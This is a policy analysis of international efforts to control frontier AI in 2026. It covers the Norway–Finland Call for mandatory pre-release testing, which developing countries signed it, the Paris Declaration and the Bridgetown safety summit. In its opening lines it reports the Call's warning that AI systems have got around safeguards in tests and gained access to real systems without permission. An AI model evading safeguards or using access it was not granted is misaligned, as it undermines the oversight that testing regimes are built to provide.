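On 21 September 2026, just before world leaders spoke at the UN, Norway and Finland published a short appeal. The Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that AI systems have got around safeguards in tests and gained access to real systems without permission. It makes three requests:

1. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
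2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses an agreed threshold of capability.

This is narrow safety, and it is far more specific than anything the G77 has adopted. The Call had 22 names at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Five of the countries belong to the G77: Kenya, South Africa and three rich countries, Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya and South Africa were the only signatories from Africa, and none came from Latin America or the Caribbean.

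The absences are more informative when compared with two other texts. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a broad statement, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists its signatories. Leaders then signed a declaration on frontier safety in Paris on 9 November 2026.

| Country | Paris statement, February 2025 | Call, at its launch in September 2026 | Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 |
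|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bahrain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | No | No | Yes |

Nine of these eleven countries accepted a general statement on inclusive AI, but only four of the nine signed the demand for mandatory tests when it came out. BRICS also split: South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed, while Brazil, Russia, India, China and Indonesia did not.

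None of the absent developing countries appears to have explained its decision. India told the UN that month that each nation had a right to shape its own AI ecosystem, and Nigeria warned against "paranoia", so both may have disliked the text's tone or the idea of an international institution. India also has companies that train their own models and might one day face the tests. Brazil and Indonesia had just joined the Chinese-led organisation, but this can't fully explain their absence, because Kazakhstan signed both. Some governments may have had too little time to consider the text.

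Not signing the Call is weak evidence of opposition to it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that Britain, France and Japan also did not sign. All three signed the November declaration, which cites the Call with approval.

More governments joined later, and by 20 November 32 states and the European Commission supported the Call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Even if all 12 newcomers belonged to the G77, only 17 of its 134 members, or about 13%, would have signed. So the bloc has no common position in favour of the Call, though it hasn't taken one against it.

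There is also little sign that developing countries helped write the Call. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, present it as the initiative of Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The Office of the President of Finland (2026), in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, also credits those two and says they encouraged others to join. Two phrases do reflect developing countries' concerns. The Call says oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and it asks for evaluation to be available in all regions. Without earlier drafts, it is impossible to tell whether Kenya or South Africa asked for these words or the Nordic drafters added them to attract such countries.

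Kenya's signature is still notable because it had spent eight months negotiating for the G77 on the UN bodies and belongs to the International Network that tests advanced models. It could therefore explain frontier testing to other developing countries, and tell the Nordic sponsors about those countries' worries over money and access. South Africa brings more diplomatic weight and BRICS membership. Neither needed the bloc's permission to sign, which is an advantage of an open appeal over a negotiated text.

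The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) goes further than the Call in that companies also signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and six others promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut down models they control. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Sierra Leone and Bahrain were the only developing countries among the nine governments that signed on the day. Sierra Leone had already tried to influence rules on a technology it doesn't build when it hosted the West African meeting on autonomous weapons in 2024. The repository could be valuable to a country that can't get early access to models, unless companies treat most of their results as sensitive.

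### Barbados puts safety back in the title

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Barbados, a Caribbean state of fewer than 300,000 people, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which it had arranged with the UN. About 150 people were expected in person or online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of safety institutes, members of the UN panel, an American diplomat and Chinese experts. Barbados made safety the subject of its summit, whereas India had dropped "safety" from its summit's declaration in February.

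The organisers wanted to discuss Guterres's proposal for a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, but did not plan a negotiated text. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. A second session was to deal with access, inclusion and languages. This combination seems more likely to attract the G77 than the Call alone, because it offers governments help as well as making demands of companies.

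The UN panel published a short brief the day before the summit. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the brief's main advice, that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build small ones for particular tasks. Data would be the most reusable investment but currently attracts the least money. The panel says these approaches let countries "sidestep many AI risks" while frontier models get effective guardrails before and during use.

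That is good advice for a ministry choosing software, but it covers only the risks a country brings in with its own systems. If a hospital in Bridgetown runs a small, well-tested model, criminals abroad can still attack its network with a much stronger one. Gill made the same point about risks that cross borders, citing World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six in total. A framework from Bridgetown could set out what such a team should do, but low-income countries would still need money to hire one, and the UN resolution leaves that to voluntary donors.
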